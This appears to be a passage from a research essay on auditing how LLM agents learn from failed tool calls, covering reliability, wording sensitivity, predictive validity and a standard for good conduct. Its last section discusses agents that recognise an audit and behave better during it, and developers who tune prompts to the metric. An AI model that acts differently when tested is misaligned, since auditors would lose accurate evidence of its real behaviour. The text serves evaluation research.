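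Each run had 90 turns, and the working group could change without warning after turns 15, 40 and 65. After turns 40 and 65, Ye copied the saved session into three branches. A different group started working in two of them, and nothing changed in the third. Each model had 16 of these branching runs.

The table's middle columns cover the 25 turns after a switch to a group that had never worked before. The last two columns give Ye's accuracy score, which is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change point. The adaptive prompt was an instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and to change groups as soon as it failed.

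| Model | Calls to the working group | Turns that omitted it | Tasks completed | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 34% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 57% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks even though only a quarter of its calls went to the working group, because it usually called that group alongside the others. DeepSeek was more likely to settle on one group and stay there. In one run, it kept calling two tools from the first group every turn, long after they had stopped working. With two calls per turn, even the slow learner in the worked example would have left that group after four turns.

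That DeepSeek run also shows why feedback is hard to score outside a game. After the tools failed, the agent took a meeting time from a different tool and drafted the email. Ye's checker counted the turn as a failure, but the simulated user never complained, so the agent may have had little reason to think anything was wrong. The standard learning model also requires one choice and one reward per round, but these agents often called several groups in a turn. An auditor would have to decide how to code such turns before fitting the model.

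### Reliability across repeats

A disposition has to show up again when the auditor repeats the test. Psychologists often measure this consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between participants. A value of 1 means perfect reliability, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor.

People's learning rates often fail this test. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, tested 69 people on a bandit task and 47 on a reversal task, each twice, five weeks apart. They also simulated learners whose parameters stayed the same. The table gives intraclass correlations from hierarchical fits with separate learning rates for wins and losses.

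| Parameter | Bandit: people | Bandit: simulated | Reversal: people | Reversal: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for wins | 0.22 | 0.62 | about 0 | 0.58 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Inverse temperature | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The simulated learners show that the tasks were long enough to detect a stable loss learning rate, so people's low scores must come mostly from changes in how they played or from something the equations leave out. Personality questionnaires given to the same people scored between 0.67 and 0.93.

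Correlations between sessions vary widely across other human studies. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* found about 0.6 for both learning rates in a four-armed bandit. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* found 0.53 for losses and 0.23 for wins. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* found −0.45 for learning from punishment, so people who learned fast from punishment in one session tended to learn slowly from it in the other, although most of the study's other measures were fairly reliable.

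Practice is one reason people's fitted parameters change between sessions. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* found that sensitivity to reward and punishment nearly tripled between the first session and a second one three days later. A language model with fixed weights that starts each session with an empty memory has no practice effect, which helps auditors, but an agent that keeps notes between sessions could have one.

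An intraclass correlation needs differences between participants, but repeated runs of one model barely differ. In the fixed-odds bandits of Wang and colleagues, run-level reliability was high for the learning rate but near zero for the inverse temperature, which was stuck at its upper limit. Sohail and colleagues found so little variation between copies of a model that they considered the links between fitted parameters and behaviour interpretable only in people. It makes more sense to check whether repeated tests rank different agents in the same order.

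Runs of the same agent can also split into distinct patterns, which an average learning rate would hide. In Ye's test, just before the change at turn 40, 12 of DeepSeek's 16 runs had settled on the group that was working at the time and 4 had not.

### Stability across wording and cover story

Using a single prompt can make an audit look more reliable than it is. Suppose the standard deviation of learning rates is 0.15 between agents, 0.10 between equivalent wordings, and 0.05 between repeats of one wording. Reliability appears to be 0.90 if every agent gets the same wording, but falls to 0.64 if each gets a different one. Averaging over ten wordings per agent raises it to 0.95.

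Some broad patterns survive a change of setting. Ye repeated a shorter version of the test in a second harness, with four runs each for three of the models. DeepSeek again omitted the working group in about three quarters of the turns after it changed to a new one, and GPT-5.5 again kept calling it alongside others. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left to direct themselves, two models kept their overall pattern of behaviour when the prompt was reworded, but one of them went from probing boundaries in about three turns per run to almost none. A learning rate is also a matter of degree, so it may change just as easily.

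The tools' descriptions also affected how many groups of tools the models called. When Ye described five groups of cloud-storage tools as parts of one service, GPT-5.5 called all five every turn, but when the descriptions made them rival providers, it called about one. Across all models and both sets of tools, the models called fewer groups per turn with the rival descriptions in 53 of 64 matched pairs.

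Even text unrelated to the task can change exploration. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. They put the text before a ten-round two-armed bandit game, using three texts of each kind and running 200 games per text.

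GPT-3.5 explored more after the anxious texts than after the happy ones, both randomly and towards uncertain options. It also followed estimated values less closely and earned less. The result is weaker than 600 games per mood would suggest, because the games used only three texts, which also differed in subject. The study tested one model, now long out of date, and compared exploration after anxious texts with exploration after happy texts, not neutral ones. Still, the study shows that an audit should include the kinds of messages users send, including distressed ones.

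A prompt can change the fitted parameters without making the audit unreliable. The adaptive prompt in Ye's test was an instruction about how to respond to failure, so an agent with that prompt is a different agent and needs its own audit. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should make little difference. If it makes a large difference, the fitted parameters depend more on the wording than on the agent.

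### Prediction of behaviour in realistic tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes predictive validity (how well a test predicts future performance) from ecological validity (how relevant it is to real settings). *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes comparing models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in practical tasks. A fitted learning rate would also need to be compared with the agent's behaviour in practical tasks.

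The best positive evidence concerns other propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated tendencies such as risk aversion from one set of questions, and these estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining the estimates with measures of capability gave better predictions than either alone. However, they had used prompts to push models towards both extremes, which probably made the differences easier to detect than those between ordinary agents.

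A reinforcement-learning model can fit an agent's choices better than rival models and still mislead an auditor about how the agent behaves. In one game studied by Sohail and colleagues, a language model plays an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk. With the usual prompt, a reinforcement-learning model fitted the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 better than three rival models. But when the researchers simulated new games from the fitted parameters, the simulated employee worked in 66% of rounds for DeepSeek and 59% for GPT-4.1, while the language models themselves had worked in 1.4% and 4.8%.

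Asking the language models to predict the employer's move first also changed which cognitive model fit best. For DeepSeek, it was now one that tracks the employer's past moves, and for GPT-4.1, one that also anticipates the employer's reactions. In those conditions the simulations matched real behaviour much better, so the method can work when the fitted model suits the agent.

The missing experiment would fit agents' loss learning rates in bandit games and test whether those rates predict failed calls in a harness like Ye's. It would need many agents, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant with five agents, and about 0.44 with twenty.

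### A standard for good conduct

No learning rate is good or bad in itself, so an auditor also needs a standard to judge it by. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task an "ideal band", the range of a propensity, such as risk-taking, within which an agent is likely to succeed. For example, if an agent can choose a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, the 50% chance of $30 pays the most on average. An overcautious agent would miss it by taking the sure $10, and a reckless agent would miss it by taking the 1% chance of $500.

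The loss learning rate also has such a band, because good tools sometimes fail by chance. The table extends the worked example under the assumption that every success returns the tool's value to 1.

| Loss learning rate | Failed calls before leaving a broken tool | Average calls before wrongly leaving a tool that fails 10% of the time | The same, for a tool that fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
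| 0.10 | 7 | 11 million | 6,500 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 11,000 | 175 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 110 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

A learning rate of 0.30 may be sensible if tools fail by chance 10% of the time and failed calls have serious consequences. If tools fail 30% of the time, an agent with that learning rate would abandon a working tool about every 14 calls. The right range therefore depends on how often tools fail and how serious each mistake is. Human averages are a poor substitute because they come from other tasks and often change when people are retested.

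An agent should not average every kind of feedback. A refused permission is an instruction, and an agent that needs seven refusals before it stops has a problem, however noisy its environment is. An audit should test such cases separately from ordinary failures. Ye's results also show that the choice of measure matters. An agent that calls several groups at once is robust to failures but makes more calls, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much the operator values speed.

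### Agents that recognise the test, and developers who train to it

An agent that recognises an audit may behave better during it than afterwards, and changing the rewards doesn't disguise a familiar task. Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for explicit mentions of a test, benchmark or experiment, and found them in none of DeepSeek's 35,095 entries and 37 of MiMo's 44,240. This is reassuring, but a word search can't detect recognition that the model doesn't write down. A stronger check would compare the audit with logs from real work, where tools sometimes fail by accident. If the agent switches after two failures in the audit but after ten in the logs, the audit estimate is of little use, whatever causes the difference.

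Developers can also train or prompt an agent to do well on the metric. *CogBench* criticises performance-only benchmarks for becoming training targets, but measures of behaviour can become targets too. The adaptive prompt raised GPT-5.5's accuracy in Ye's test sixfold with a few sentences. In effect, it was an instruction to use a very high loss learning rate. That rate is ideal in a test where every failure means the tool has stopped working. With tools that fail 10% of the time by chance, the same instruction would make the agent leave a good tool about once every ten calls.

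Ye suggests giving tools random failures in future versions. An auditor could also change the failure rate from one test to the next without telling the developer. No fixed learning rate would then do well in every test, so the agent would have to adjust to how reliable its tools were.
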